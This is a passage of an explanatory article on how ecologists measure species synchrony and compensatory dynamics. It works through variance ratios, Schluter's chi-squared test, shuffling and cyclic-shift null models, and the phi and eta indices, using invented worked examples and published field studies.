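# Measuring species synchrony and the rarity of compensatory dynamics in nature

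## Fluctuating together, independently or in compensation

Species synchrony is the tendency of species living in the same place to become abundant or scarce at the same time. Ecologists measure it from surveys that follow several species at one site over many years. Compensatory dynamics are the opposite pattern, in which some species gain as others lose, so that the changes partly cancel. Species may also fluctuate independently. The difference matters to anything that depends on the whole set of species, such as the pollination of crops or the grazing by fish that keeps algae off a coral reef. Ecologists have also used it as evidence in an old dispute about whether competition or weather changes populations more from year to year. The same arithmetic applies to a portfolio of shares, or to a group of AI systems that may or may not fail on the same tasks.

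### What ecologists record

Here, a community means the species counted together at one place over time, which are seldom all the species that live there. In *Species Accumulation Stabilizes the Synchronous Responses to the Environment of Vertebrate Communities*, Picó, Almaraz and Godoy (2026) gathered 124 records of birds, mammals and reptiles from around the world. The records each cover 2 to 46 species and run for 10 to 87 years, with a mean of 22 years.

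Field teams record abundance in different ways. *Biodiversity stabilizes plant communities through statistical-averaging effects rather than compensatory dynamics* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) analysed data from nine grassland sites in the United States. Once a year, some teams estimated the percentage of ground that each plant species covered, and others measured each species' biomass in grams per square metre. *Looking for compensation at multiple scales in a wetland bird community* (Barraquand, Picoche and colleagues, 2022) used bird counts that staff made over 35 years in 18 sectors of a wetland reserve on the French Atlantic coast. It took the highest count of each species in each month as that species' abundance, and entered a zero where the staff had reported none.

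Whatever the unit, the record is a table with one row per date and one column per species. The invented example below is small enough to check by hand.

| Year | Species A | Species B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| 2 | 12 | 21 | 33 |
| 3 | 10 | 19 | 29 |
| 4 | 14 | 23 | 37 |
| 5 | 6 | 17 | 23 |
| Mean | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Variance | 8 | 4 | 22.4 |

The mean is the average count over the years. The variance measures how far the counts stray from the mean, and is the average of the squared yearly deviations from it. For species A the deviations are −2, 2, 0, 4 and −4, their squares add up to 40, and the variance is 40/5 = 8. (Most software divides by one less than the number of years. Either divisor leads to the same results below, provided it is used throughout.) The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the counts. It is about 2.8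 for A and 2 for B.

A standard deviation of 2.8 is large for a species that averages 10 but trivial for one that averages 1,000. Ecologists therefore divide the standard deviation by the mean to get the coefficient of variation, which is 28% for A and 10% for B. A steady population or community has a low coefficient of variation, and many papers define stability as its inverse, the mean divided by the standard deviation.

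The covariance of A and B is the average, across years, of A's deviation from its mean multiplied by B's. The product is positive in years when both species are above their means or both are below, and negative when one is above and the other below. In the table the covariance is 5.2, so A and B rise and fall together. Because covariance grows with the size of the fluctuations, it is hard to compare across pairs of species. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations removes the scale and gives the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1. For A and B it is 0.92.

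### The variance of a total

In any year, the total's deviation from its own mean is the sum of the species' deviations. Call these a and b. Squaring the sum gives

(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab,

and averaging each term over the years turns the squares into variances and the product into a covariance:

Var(A + B) = Var(A) + Var(B) + 2 Cov(A, B).

The table bears this out: 8 + 4 + 2 × 5.2 = 22.4. With more species, the squaring produces one squared term for every species and a doubled product for every pair, so that in general

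**variance of the total = sum of the species' variances + 2 × sum of the covariances over all pairs.**

This holds exactly for any table of numbers, whatever the organisms or the shape of their fluctuations. *The Ecological Consequences of Changes in Biodiversity* (Tilman 1999) used it as the starting point for an analysis of community stability. It is also the basis of the variance ratio (VR), the oldest of the common synchrony statistics. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of species, so weak covariances can matter a good deal when there are many of them. Ten species, for example, have ten variances and 45 covariances.

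To see what the covariance term does, suppose two species each average 100 with a standard deviation of 20, so that each has a variance of 400 and a coefficient of variation of 20%.

| Correlation | Variance of total | Standard deviation of total | Coefficient of variation of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1,600 | 40 | 20% |
| +0.5 | 1,200 | 34.6 | 17% |
| 0 | 800 | 28.3 | 14% |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

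At a correlation of +1, the two species behave like one larger species, and their total is as variable relative to its mean as either of them. At −1, a gain in one species is matched by an equal loss in the other, so the total stays constant. At 0, the covariance is zero and the variances add. The total's standard deviation is then 1.41 times that of either species while its mean is twice as large, so the total is relatively steadier than either species even though neither responds to the other. In the +0.5 row, the species fluctuate together, but the total is still steadier relative to its mean than either of them.

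### Three ways for a total to be steady

A steady total is therefore weak evidence that species offset one another. Picó and colleagues list three different routes to one.

A community's total abundance can be stable simply because one species makes up most of it and hardly fluctuates. For example, a community might have one species with a mean abundance of 900 and a standard deviation of 45, and two rare species that each average 50 with a standard deviation of 25. The rare species have coefficients of variation of 50%, but even if all three species fluctuated in perfect synchrony, the total's would be only 9.5%. *Understanding diversity–stability relationships* (Thibaut, Connolly and He, 2012) shows more generally that the variability of the total depends on the species' synchrony and their average coefficient of variation, weighted by abundance so that common species matter most. The total's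 coefficient of variation can never exceed that weighted average.

Statistical averaging is the second route, and the one at work in the middle rows of the table above. Adding up parts that are imperfectly correlated steadies the sum relative to the parts, because their good and bad years do not all coincide. For S species with the same mean, the same variance and the same correlation r between every pair, the identity gives

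coefficient of variation of total ÷ coefficient of variation of one species = √[(1 + (S − 1)r) / S].

Ten independent species lower the ratio to 0.32, and ten species with a correlation of 0.3 between every pair still lower it to 0.61. Positive correlation does limit the reduction. At r = 0.3, the ratio cannot fall below √0.3, or about 0.55, however many species are added. Of the vertebrate communities studied by Picó and colleagues, 46%, the largest group, had a positive average correlation between species and a total that averaging had stabilized.

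*The statistical inevitability of stability-diversity relationships in community ecology* argued that averaging alone will almost always make measured stability rise with the number of species. Tilman added that this depends on how variance changes with abundance, because each species becomes rarer if a richer community divides the same total abundance among more species. If a species' variance is proportional to its mean raised to the power z, a community of N equally abundant, independent species is N^((z − 1)/2) times as stable as a community of one. When z is 2, each species keeps the same coefficient of variation as it becomes rarer, and stability grows with the square root of N. When z is 1, the greater relative variability of rarer species exactly cancels the benefit of averaging, and when z is below 1, the richer community is less stable. In all these cases the total is still steadier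 than its members, but a community of many species is not necessarily steadier than a community of few.

The third case is compensatory dynamics, in which the covariances sum to a negative number. The second term of the identity then subtracts from the first, so the total varies less than it would if the same species fluctuated independently.

Zhao and colleagues separated the effect of averaging from that of compensation by calculating how stable each grassland would have been if its species had kept their own means and variances but had covariances of zero. Any stabilisation in that hypothetical community comes from averaging. Any difference in stability between it and the real community is the compensatory effect, which comes from the covariances. Across the nine sites, grasslands with more species were more stable. Averaging rose clearly with the number of species, while compensation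 showed no significant trend, although sites with stronger compensation were also more stable. In two experiments that varied the number of species planted, averaging again rose with diversity, but in one of them individual species also fluctuated more and the richer plots were no more stable. The plots were small, and Zhao and colleagues point out that chance births and deaths in small plots make species fluctuate independently, which favours averaging. The results might differ over larger areas.

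### Why many species cannot all oppose one another

Two species can be perfect opposites. Three cannot. If B falls whenever A rises, and C also falls whenever A rises, then B and C are falling together. The identity turns this into a limit. A variance cannot be negative, so in the formula for S species with equal correlations, 1 + (S − 1)r must be at least zero, which means

r ≥ −1/(S − 1).

The limit is −1 for two species, −0.5 for three, about −0.11 for ten, and about −0.02 for the 46 species of the largest vertebrate community. The same limit applies to the average correlation when the pairs differ, which you can show by rescaling every species to a variance of 1 before adding them up.

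If ten equally variable species are at this limit, compensation is complete and their total is constant, yet the average correlation between pairs of species is only −0.11. In a 20-year record, two unrelated species will often have a correlation of at least 0.2, positive or negative, by chance. Comparing species in pairs is therefore a poor way to detect compensation in a species-rich community, and the usual statistics use the community total instead. The average correlation in such a community can also be as high as +1 but can barely fall below zero.

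Unequal variances can also prevent full compensation. Barraquand and colleagues note that when one species fluctuates more than all the others combined, the others cannot fully offset it. If its standard deviation is 50 and the others' add up to 30, the total's standard deviation is at least 20.

### Competition, weather and the fixed total

Ecologists usually present competition and environmental forcing as opposing explanations for these patterns. When species compete for a scarce resource, such as soil nitrogen for plants or roosting sites for birds, those that do well leave less for the others. Tilman therefore expected many of the covariances among competitors to be negative. Environmental forcing is variation in weather or other outside conditions that affects several species at once. A drought that sets back most of the plants in a meadow, for example, makes their covariances positive.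 In *Compensatory dynamics are rare in natural ecological communities*, Houlahan, Currie and colleagues (2007) framed their survey of 41 communities as a contest between the two explanations. They found mostly positive covariances, which started a long argument.

Weather can also make species fluctuate in opposite directions, so the two explanations do not correspond exactly to the two signs. At the French reserve, ducks prefer water deep enough to dabble in and wading birds feed on exposed mud, so a change in water level can favour one group and harm the other without any competition between them. *The Causes and Consequences of Compensatory Dynamics in Ecological Communities* (Gonzalez and Loreau, 2009), a standard review, attributes compensation more to such differences in response than to competition. It adds that several outside influences usually act at once, and that a strong one that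 affects all the species in the same way can hide a weaker one that drives them in opposite directions.

There is one situation in which the sign is never in doubt. Suppose the community always contains the same total number of individuals, so that a newcomer can establish itself only where another has died. Ecologists call this the zero-sum assumption. It is part of the neutral theory of Stephen Hubbell, which treats individuals of all species as equivalent and lets chance decide which of them die and which reproduce. A constant total has a variance of zero, and the identity becomes

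2 × sum of the covariances = −(sum of the species' variances).

As long as any species fluctuates, the right-hand side is negative, so the covariances must be negative on balance. Some pairs may still move together, but any change in one species is exactly offset by the others combined. Houlahan and colleagues therefore predicted that if totals stay nearly constant, species should show strong negative covariance on average. Converting counts into shares of the total before looking for compensation has the same effect. Shares always add up to 100%, so their covariances are negative on balance even when the counts of every species rose and fell together.

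Few real communities have a fixed total size. *Non‐zero‐sum neutrality test for the tropical rain forest community* lists constant community size among the auxiliary assumptions that have led critics to call Hubbell's model unrealistic, and Picó and colleagues note that most natural systems do not meet it. When the total can vary, the identity no longer fixes the sign of the covariances. Gonzalez and Loreau describe a neutral model in which species still compete for shares of the community but its total size varies. In this model, the expected covariance between species' abundances is positive.

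## The variance ratio and its tests

If every covariance in a community were zero, the variance of the total would equal the sum of the species' variances. The variance ratio compares the real total with that benchmark:

**VR = variance of the total ÷ sum of the species' variances.**

Substituting the identity for the numerator gives

VR = 1 + 2 × (sum of the covariances) ÷ (sum of the variances).

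VR is above 1 when the covariances sum to a positive value (synchrony) and below 1 when they sum to a negative value (compensation). Species that fluctuate independently have a ratio close to 1 in a long record. However, a ratio close to 1 does not imply independence, because large positive and negative covariances can cancel out.

### A worked example

Here are invented counts of three species over four years.

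| Year | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 23 |
| 2 | 14 | 9 | 4 | 27 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 21 |
| 4 | 14 | 9 | 6 | 29 |
| Mean | 12 | 8 | 5 | 25 |
| Variance | 4 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The species' variances add up to 6 and the total's variance is 10, so VR = 10/6 = 1.67. The extra 4 comes from the covariances. A and B are both low in years 1 and 3 and both high in years 2 and 4. The product of their deviations is 2 in every year, so their covariance is 2, and it enters the identity twice. For A and C the products are −2, −2, 2 and 2, which average zero, and B and C also have a covariance of zero. One pair out of three therefore produces the whole excess, but VR alone doesn't show this.

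The ratio also shows how much the covariances change the steadiness of the total. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A new variance ratio metric to detect the timescale of compensatory dynamics*, credit Peterson (1975) with this relation: the squared coefficient of variation of the total equals VR times the value it would have if the species were independent. In the example, the total's coefficient of variation is 12.6%, and without the covariance between A and B it would be 9.8%. (Their paper writes VR as φ, a symbol that usually stands for a different index.)

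Robson proposed the variance ratio in 1972, according to *Co-occurrence*, the manual for EcoSim, a program that tests whether species occur together by chance. Peterson used the ratio to study stability. Dolph Schluter's *A Variance Test for Detecting Species Associations* (1984) added a significance test, and most later papers cite it as the source of the method.

### Presence and absence

Many surveys record only whether a species was there. The same formula works if presence counts as 1 and absence as 0. A species that occurs in a proportion p of the samples has a mean of p. Its deviation is 1 − p in the samples where it occurs and −p in the others, so its variance is

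p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The total for a sample is now the number of species in it, and VR is the variance of that number divided by the sum of p(1 − p) over all species. Suppose two species each occur in half the samples, so each has a variance of 0.25. If they always occur together, every sample has two species or none, the variance of the total is 1, and VR is 2. If each occurs only where the other is missing, every sample has exactly one species and VR is 0.

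Ecologists mostly use this form to compare places, such as islands or small plots, at one time. A ratio above 1 then means that species tend to occur in the same places. It doesn't show whether they rise and fall in the same years.

With presence–absence data, VR depends only on how many samples each species occupies and how many species each sample contains. Rearranging which species occur together does not change VR as long as those totals stay the same. EcoSim's manual therefore recommends thinking of VR as a measure of how much the number of species varies from sample to sample.

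This makes the ratio sensitive to empty samples. If ten samples each contain three species, drawn from a pool of six that each occur in five samples, the number of species never varies and VR is 0. Adding one empty sample raises VR to 0.5, and adding five raises it to 1.5. Including all five would therefore change an ecologist's conclusion from perfect compensation to a positive association.

### Schluter's chi-squared test

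Even independent species rarely produce a ratio of exactly 1, so ecologists need to know how far chance alone is likely to move it. Schluter's test multiplies the ratio by the number of samples. The usual form, as in *Niches, interspecific associations, and community stability of main understory regeneration species*, is

W = N × VR,

where N is the number of samples. If the species are independent, W approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with N degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of N squared, independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

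W is the sum, over all N samples, of the squared deviation in the number of species, divided by the sum of p(1 − p) over all species. When many species occur independently, the number in a sample is roughly normal, with variance equal to the sum of p(1 − p). Each of the N terms in W is then roughly the square of a standard normal variable, so W roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with N degrees of freedom. The mean of that distribution is N, which corresponds to a VR of 1.

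Researchers usually accept independence if W falls between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the distribution. *The ecological niche characteristics and interspecific associations of plant species* correctly describes these as 90% limits. A 2026 camera-trap survey of animals living alongside Asian elephants, *Spatial Associations and Co-Occurrence Networks of Sympatric Species*, used the same limits but called them 95% limits, so its chance of a false positive is 10% rather than the stated 5%. The test remains common, and *Niche, Interspecific Associations, and Community Stability of Dominant Woody Plants* applied it in 2026 to birch forests in Tibet.

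For the three invented species, W is 4 × 1.67 = 6.67. This falls within the 90% limits for N = 4, which are 0.71 and 9.49, so the result is not significant, although three species are too few for the approximation.

The test needs enough species for their total to be roughly normal. With counts instead of presences, an outbreak of a single species can break that assumption. The test also assumes that the samples are independent and equally suitable for each species. If some samples are better than others, more species will occur in them, and W will be too high even if no species affects another.

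### Shuffling each species' years

A randomization test replaces the chi-squared distribution with one built from the data. Gotelli (2000), in *Null model analysis of species co-occurrence patterns*, sets out the general procedure. For VR and a record of several years, it runs as follows:

1. Calculate VR for the real record.
2. Put each species' counts in a random order, independently of the other species.
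3. Calculate VR for the shuffled record.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, typically 1,000.
5. Find the proportion of shuffled records with a ratio at least as high as the real one (or, when testing for compensation, at least as low).

Shuffling leaves each species with the same counts, so its mean and variance stay the same and only the covariances between species change. The test does not require totals to be normally distributed. Ulrich and Gotelli (2010), in *Null model analysis of species associations using abundance data*, suggest that randomization may suit abundance data better than standard parametric statistics because it requires fewer assumptions.

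The example is small enough to work through every possibility. Keeping A in place and rearranging B and C gives 36 equally likely arrangements.

| VR | Arrangements out of 36 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.33 | 8 |
| 0.67 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 1.33 | 4 |
| 1.67 | 8 |
| 2.67 | 1 |

The average is exactly 1, and nine of the 36 arrangements have a ratio of 1.67 or more. Chance would produce at least this much synchrony a quarter of the time, even though A and B have a correlation of 1.

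Gotelli checked how often randomization tests give false positives. He started from a table of 17 finch species on 19 West Indian islands and used four methods to generate random tables based on its totals, 100 with each method. When the test shuffled each species' occurrences among the islands, VR differed significantly from chance in 10% of the random tables, which is the right rate for a test that allows 5% at each end. When the test instead shuffled the species within each island, which makes rare species as likely to occur as common ones, the result was significant for 77%. A null model for VR therefore has to preserve how common each species is.

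Unlike islands, years have a natural order. Many populations are autocorrelated, meaning that a high count tends to follow a high count, because animals live for several years or because a large generation leaves many offspring. Two such populations can rise or fall together for a decade by chance. Shuffling the years breaks up these long runs, so the shuffled ratios cluster too closely around 1 and the observed ratio looks more unusual than it is.

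If each species' count has a correlation of 0.7 with its count the year before, then by a standard approximation, 30 years of data contain about as much information on the covariance between two species as ten independent years. A test that should give false positives 5% of the time would give them about 25% of the time, some for synchrony and some for compensation. The chi-squared test has the same problem because it also treats the years as independent. According to *Community Stability Metrics*, a guide to software for these calculations, early papers that used VR either had no significance test or relied on full shuffling.

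Shuffling also assumes that all years are equally good or, in a spatial survey, that all sites are. According to the documentation of *v_ratio*, a function that calculates the ratio, a high value may only reflect differences among sites. Gotelli's second dataset shows how much this assumption can matter. It came from 25 insect traps set in a grid five metres across in a Virginia field, 13 of which caught no ants. VR was 0.98, which was not significantly different from the null expectation when the traps were treated as equivalent. Under a null model that assumed traps with more species were in better spots, the same ratio was significantly low (p = 0.034), which would suggest that the ants avoided one another. Gotelli preferred the first result because the traps were standardized and the habitat was uniform.

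For a record of several years, the equivalent question is whether to treat a drought year as an ordinary year. If it is treated as one, the drought's effect will appear as synchrony. The dispute over Houlahan and colleagues' survey is partly about whether independence is a realistic null model for species that share the same weather.

### Shifting whole series

One way to account for autocorrelation is a cyclic shift, which keeps each species' years in sequence and changes only where the sequence starts. The computer picks a random starting year for each species, reads the counts from there to the end of the record, and then continues from the beginning. For example, starting species C in year 3 turns 6, 4, 4, 6 into 4, 6, 6, 4. Each species keeps nearly all of its year-to-year pattern, but its good years now coincide with those of other species only by chance.

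Hallett (2016) describes codyn, an R package that includes this test. By default, the package's *Variance Ratio* function reports the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the shifted ratios, and a real ratio outside that range is significant at the 5% level. The documentation suggests using many repetitions, such as 10,000. If the survey covers several plots, the function averages the ratio across them, both for the real data and for each shifted copy. Some ecologists instead use phase-scrambling, which also preserves autocorrelation. It treats each series as a sum of cycles of different lengths and gives every cycle a random starting point.

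Cyclic shifts allow far fewer arrangements than shuffling. With T years and S species there are T^(S − 1) ways to line up the series, so two species with a 15-year record have only 15. Their p-value for synchrony cannot be lower than 1/15, or about 7%, even if the real alignment has the highest variance ratio. Drawing 10,000 random shifts does not lower this limit, because the draws repeat the same 15 arrangements.

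Regular cycles reduce the number further. In the example, A and B alternate between low and high, so shifting B by two years restores the original series, while shifting it by one or three years makes it the opposite of A. C does not covary with either at any shift. Half of the arrangements have a ratio of 1.67 and the other half 0.33, so the test provides no evidence of synchrony.

Trends are a more serious problem. Suppose two species both increase steadily for 40 years, one because a disease has died out and the other because hunting has stopped. Their correlation is 1. Shifting one series splits its rise into two parts with a sudden drop between them, and the correlation can fall as low as −0.5. The real alignment is always the most synchronous of the 40 possible alignments, so the two species will seem synchronized although nothing connects them. A cyclic shift is a fair test only if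 the series has no lasting trend and its end could plausibly lead back into its beginning.

### Dominant species, cancellation and the maximum

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, so the most variable species, usually the abundant ones, have the most influence on VR. In the example, the perfect correlation between A and B raised the ratio to 1.67. If B and C had been perfectly correlated instead, with A independent of both, the ratio would have been 1.33, because C fluctuates half as much as A.

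In a larger community, one highly variable species can dominate VR. Suppose one species has a standard deviation of 50, and nine others, each with a standard deviation of 1, fluctuate in perfect synchrony with one another but independently of the first. The variance of the total is 2,500 + 9² = 2,581, the sum of the variances is 2,509, and VR is 1.03. An ecologist would conclude that the species are nearly independent, although nine of the ten are perfectly synchronized. Rescaling every species to a variance of 1 would raise the ratio to 8.2. But the rescaled ratio gives a rare plant the same weight as the dominant grass and no longer describes how steady the actual total is.

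Synchrony and compensation can also cancel each other out in the VR. Suppose the example has a fourth species, D, with counts of 10, 14, 14 and 10. Its variance is 4, and its covariance is 0 with A and B and −2 with C. The sum of the variances and the variance of the total are now both 10, so the VR is exactly 1. This is the same as for four independent species, even though the community contains a perfectly synchronized pair and a perfectly compensating pair.

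Synchrony at one timescale can cancel out compensation at another in the variance ratio (VR). Zhao and colleagues (2020) illustrated this with five artificial populations, each the sum of two waves. A small three-year wave was identical in all five, while a larger ten-year wave started at a random point in each. VR was 1.06, although the populations were synchronized on the three-year timescale and partly offset one another on the ten-year timescale. Splitting the ratio by timescale separates the two patterns.

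Comparing communities is difficult too, because the highest possible ratio differs between them. It occurs when all species are perfectly correlated, and equals

maximum VR = (sum of the standard deviations)² ÷ sum of the variances.

The maximum VR for S equally variable species is S. It is lower if their variances differ, at 2.67 for A, B and C and 1.39 for the ten species with one dominant fluctuator. A VR of 2 therefore means perfect synchrony between two equally variable species, but an average correlation of 0.05 among 20. The synchrony index φ corrects for this by dividing VR by its maximum.

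### Short records and shared counting errors

Most ecological records are short. Buckley, Day and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring change in biological communities*, cite a review of 548 studies of how communities change over time. Three quarters of the studies used fewer than 16 time points on average, and the median was seven. Dividing Schluter's chi-squared limits by N shows how widely VR can vary by chance in records of different lengths.

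| Years | Range containing 90% of ratios if species are independent |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.31 to 2.01 |
| 16 | 0.50 to 1.64 |
| 30 | 0.62 to 1.46 |
| 100 | 0.78 to 1.24 |

With seven years of data, a community could have twice the variance expected under independence, or a third of it, without giving much reason to reject independence. Autocorrelation makes the ranges even wider. A non-significant result from a short record is therefore poor evidence that species are independent. The approximation also works badly with few species, as the first row shows. The ratio for two equally variable species cannot exceed 2, so even perfect synchrony would not be significant by this test.

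More years do not remove errors that affect all the species at once. Suppose ten independent species each have a true mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. In some years the observers are experienced or the weather is clear, and they count 10% too many of everything. In equally many years they count 10% too few. The shared error adds 100 to the covariance of every pair but only 104 to each species' variance of 400. With 90 off-diagonal covariances (each of the 45 pairs counts twice),

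VR = (10 × 504 + 90 × 100) ÷ (10 × 504) = 2.8.

A modest counting error shared across species can make independent species look strongly synchronized. None of the significance tests can distinguish this error from real synchrony, because shuffling or shifting the series breaks up both in the same way. Longer records make the false result more statistically significant. Correcting the error requires information from the fieldwork, such as records of who counted, for how long and in what conditions.

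Errors made separately for each species add to the variances but not to the covariances, which pulls VR towards 1 and can hide both synchrony and compensation. Confusing two similar species creates false compensation, since every individual wrongly added to one is missing from the other.

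## The Loreau–de Mazancourt index and correlation indices

The highest possible VR differs from one community to another. In 2008 Michel Loreau and Claire de Mazancourt proposed an index that runs from 0 to 1 for any number of species. Their synchrony index is

**φ = variance of the total ÷ (sum of the species' standard deviations)².**

The denominator is the variance that the total would have if every species moved in perfect step. When two species have a correlation of 1, their covariance equals the product of their standard deviations. If those are s and t, the variance of the total is

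s² + t² + 2st = (s + t)².

The same is true for more species, so perfect synchrony always gives φ = 1. A constant total gives φ = 0. Thibaut and colleagues point out that we don't need to estimate the covariances pair by pair, because the variance of the total already includes them.

The three invented species A, B and C have standard deviations of 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 4. Their total has a variance of 10, so φ = 10/4² = 0.625.

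VR has the same numerator as φ, which makes it easy to convert one into the other:

φ = VR × (sum of the variances) ÷ (sum of the standard deviations)².

For A, B and C this is 1.67 × 6/16, or 0.625 again. The fraction 6/16, or 0.375, is what φ would be if all the covariances were zero. It measures how much averaging alone would steady the total, while VR measures how much the covariances raise or lower the total's variance. Zhao and colleagues separated averaging from compensation in grasslands in the same way.

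### What φ measures about stability

φ also connects the variability of the total with that of the species. Suppose a species has mean m and standard deviation s, and the total has mean M. The species' coefficient of variation is s/m and its share of the total is m/M. Multiplying them gives s/M, because m cancels. The average coefficient of variation, weighted by abundance, is therefore the sum of the standard deviations divided by M. Dividing the total's coefficient of variation by this average leaves the square root of φ, so

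**coefficient of variation of the total = √φ × weighted average coefficient of variation of the species.**

In the example, the weighted average is 4/25 = 16%. Multiplying by √0.625, or 0.79, gives 12.6%, which is the total's coefficient of variation. About four fifths of the species' relative variability remains in the total.

Some papers report √φ instead of φ and still call it synchrony. One is *Biodiversity–stability relationships strengthen over time in a long-term grassland experiment*. A φ of 0.19 would appear there as 0.44, so readers need to check the formula before comparing published values.

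Because the relation is exact, it limits what a correlation between φ and stability can show. Mahaut, Loiseau and colleagues (2025), in *Functional diversity shapes the stability of reef fish biomass under global change*, write it in logarithms for 215 Australian reefs:

log(stability of the total) = log(average stability of the species) − ½ log φ.

If two reefs have equally variable species, the one with the lower φ must have the steadier total. This follows from the definition of φ, so we learn nothing about the fish by finding the pattern in data. The useful questions are how much of the difference in steadiness between sites comes from φ rather than from the species' own variability, and why φ differs.

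### How the number of species changes φ

Suppose all S species have the same variance, and the average correlation between pairs is ρ. Then VR = 1 + (S − 1)ρ. The highest possible VR is S, so

φ = VR/S = ρ + (1 − ρ)/S.

Independent species have φ = 1/S. Adding species lowers φ towards ρ even if the new species are no less correlated than the old ones.

| Species | φ at ρ = 0 | φ at ρ = 0.1 | φ at ρ = 0.7 |
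|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.71 |

The Loreau–de Mazancourt index (φ) can rank a community whose species compensate as more synchronous than one whose species fluctuate together. Ten species with an average correlation of 0.1 have a variance ratio (VR) of 1.9, which indicates synchrony, but their φ is only 0.19. Two species with a correlation of −0.1 have a VR of 0.9, which indicates slight compensation, but their φ is 0.45.

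φ ranks these two communities correctly by stability. If every species has a coefficient of variation of 20%, that of the total is 8.7% for the ten species and 13.4% for the two. But the lower φ of the ten species does not mean that they offset one another more. Thibaut and colleagues describe φ as normalized independently of diversity, which is true of its end points but not of its value when species fluctuate independently.

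The effect is large enough to matter when comparing real communities. Mahaut and colleagues measure asynchrony as 1 − φ, describe it as negative covariation among species, and find more of it on tropical reefs than on temperate ones. They attribute the difference to the variety of fish traits on tropical reefs and the number of species with similar traits. But tropical reefs also have more species, and ten equally variable, independent species would have an asynchrony of 0.9 even with no negative covariance. Comparing φ on each reef with its value under independence would show how much of the difference came from covariances.

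Independent species have a φ of 1/S only if their variances are equal. One species with a standard deviation of 50 and nine with standard deviations of 1 would have a φ of 0.72 if all ten were independent. Their φ could not fall below 0.48 even if the nine less variable species all moved exactly opposite to the most variable one, because together they could cancel only 9 of its 50 units of standard deviation.

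Some ecologists use a shortcut and put the average correlation into the formula above, but this also assumes equal variances. The average correlation among A, B and C is 1/3, so the shortcut gives 0.56 instead of 0.625. If B and C had been the perfectly correlated pair instead of A and B, the average correlation would still have been 1/3, but φ would have been 0.5.

### Correlating each species with the rest

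Gross, Cardinale and colleagues (2014), in *Species richness and the temporal stability of biomass production*, needed an index with the same value under independence for any set of species. They correlated each species with the combined abundance of all the others and took the average:

**η = (1/S) × sum, over all species, of the correlation between that species and the total of the others.**

| Species | Combined counts of the other two | Correlation |
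|---|---|---|
| A | 13, 13, 11, 15 | 0.71 |
| B | 16, 18, 14, 20 | 0.89 |
| C | 17, 23, 17, 23 | 0 |

For the three invented species, η is therefore (0.71 + 0.89 + 0)/3 = 0.53.

If species fluctuate independently, none of them tends to correlate with the rest, so η is centred on 0 regardless of how many there are or how much each varies. If they are perfectly synchronous, η is 1. If total abundance is constant, the combined abundance of the others falls by exactly as much as any one species rises, so each species' correlation with the rest is −1 and η is −1. The average pairwise correlation, by contrast, can barely fall below zero when there are many species.

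With equal variances and the same correlation ρ between every pair,

η = ρ√(S − 1) ÷ √(1 + (S − 2)ρ).

The ten species that scored 0.19 on φ have an η of 0.22, and the two that scored 0.45 have an η of −0.10, so η has the right sign in both cases. It still depends somewhat on the number of species. At ρ = 0.1, η is 0.10 for two species, 0.22 for ten and 0.29 for 50. Summing more species averages out their separate fluctuations, so the sum better reflects the fluctuations they share and each species correlates more strongly with it. In the vertebrate survey by Picó and colleagues, communities with more species had lower synchrony according to φ but higher according to η.

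Gross and colleagues used η to compare plants and algae grown together with the same species grown alone. Some experiments planted each species in its own plot as well as in mixtures. The researchers calculated η for the most diverse mixtures and then for the separate plots, treating the separate plots as if they formed one community. Species in separate plots cannot compete with each other, so their synchrony shows how similarly they respond to the weather and other shared conditions. (Gonzalez and Loreau note that φ can also measure the synchrony of such responses.)

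In 20 of 21 experiments, η was lower in the mixtures. The average fell from 0.50 to 0.10 in grasslands and from 0.54 to 0.34 in algae. In the seven grassland experiments with at least four years of data, it fell from 0.37 to 0.00. Gross and colleagues conclude that interactions between species generate compensatory dynamics. On average, though, species in mixtures still fluctuated in synchrony or almost independently, so the interactions weakened synchrony but did not make the covariances negative overall. Part of the drop may be an artefact. Most species are rarer in a mixture, so counting errors and chance births and deaths make up more of their recorded fluctuations and reduce the correlations.

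### Weighting common species

η weights every species equally, however rare it is. In *Land use imperils plant and animal community stability through changes in asynchrony*, Blüthgen, Simons and colleagues (2016) weighted each correlation by the species' share of total abundance over all years, because the synchrony of common species matters more to the stability of the total. In the example, species A, B and C make up 48%, 32% and 20% of the individuals, and weighting by these shares raises η from 0.53 to 0.63. The weighted value is close to φ only by coincidence.

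Blüthgen and colleagues followed 2,671 species of plants, arthropods, birds and bats at 300 German forest and grassland sites for four to six years. They found that asynchrony, measured as the weighted η with its sign reversed, explained differences in stability better than diversity did for nearly every group. Their conclusions were the same with the unweighted index. *Asynchrony among local communities stabilises ecosystem function of metacommunities*, a study of plant communities linked across space, checked its φ results with η because φ is biased by the number of species. The results were very similar.

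Even so, the indices are not interchangeable for individual sites. In the German data, the correlation between weighted and unweighted η was as low as 0.61 in some groups, so one accounted for only 37% of the variation in the other.

Mahaut and colleagues chose φ partly because ecologists advise against correlation-based indices for short records, and their data covered 14 years. Correlations estimated from a few years are noisy, and the unweighted η gives the correlations of rare species, which are often the least reliable, the same weight as any others. But φ depends on the variance of the community total, which is also uncertain in a short record.

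### When the indices disagree

The table compares communities introduced earlier with a new pair of species that are perfectly negatively correlated and have standard deviations of 50 and 10.

| Community | VR | φ | φ if independent | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1.67 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| A, B, C and D | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Ten species, ρ = 0.1 | 1.90 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
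| Two species, ρ = −0.1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| One dominant species, nine synchronized | 1.03 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
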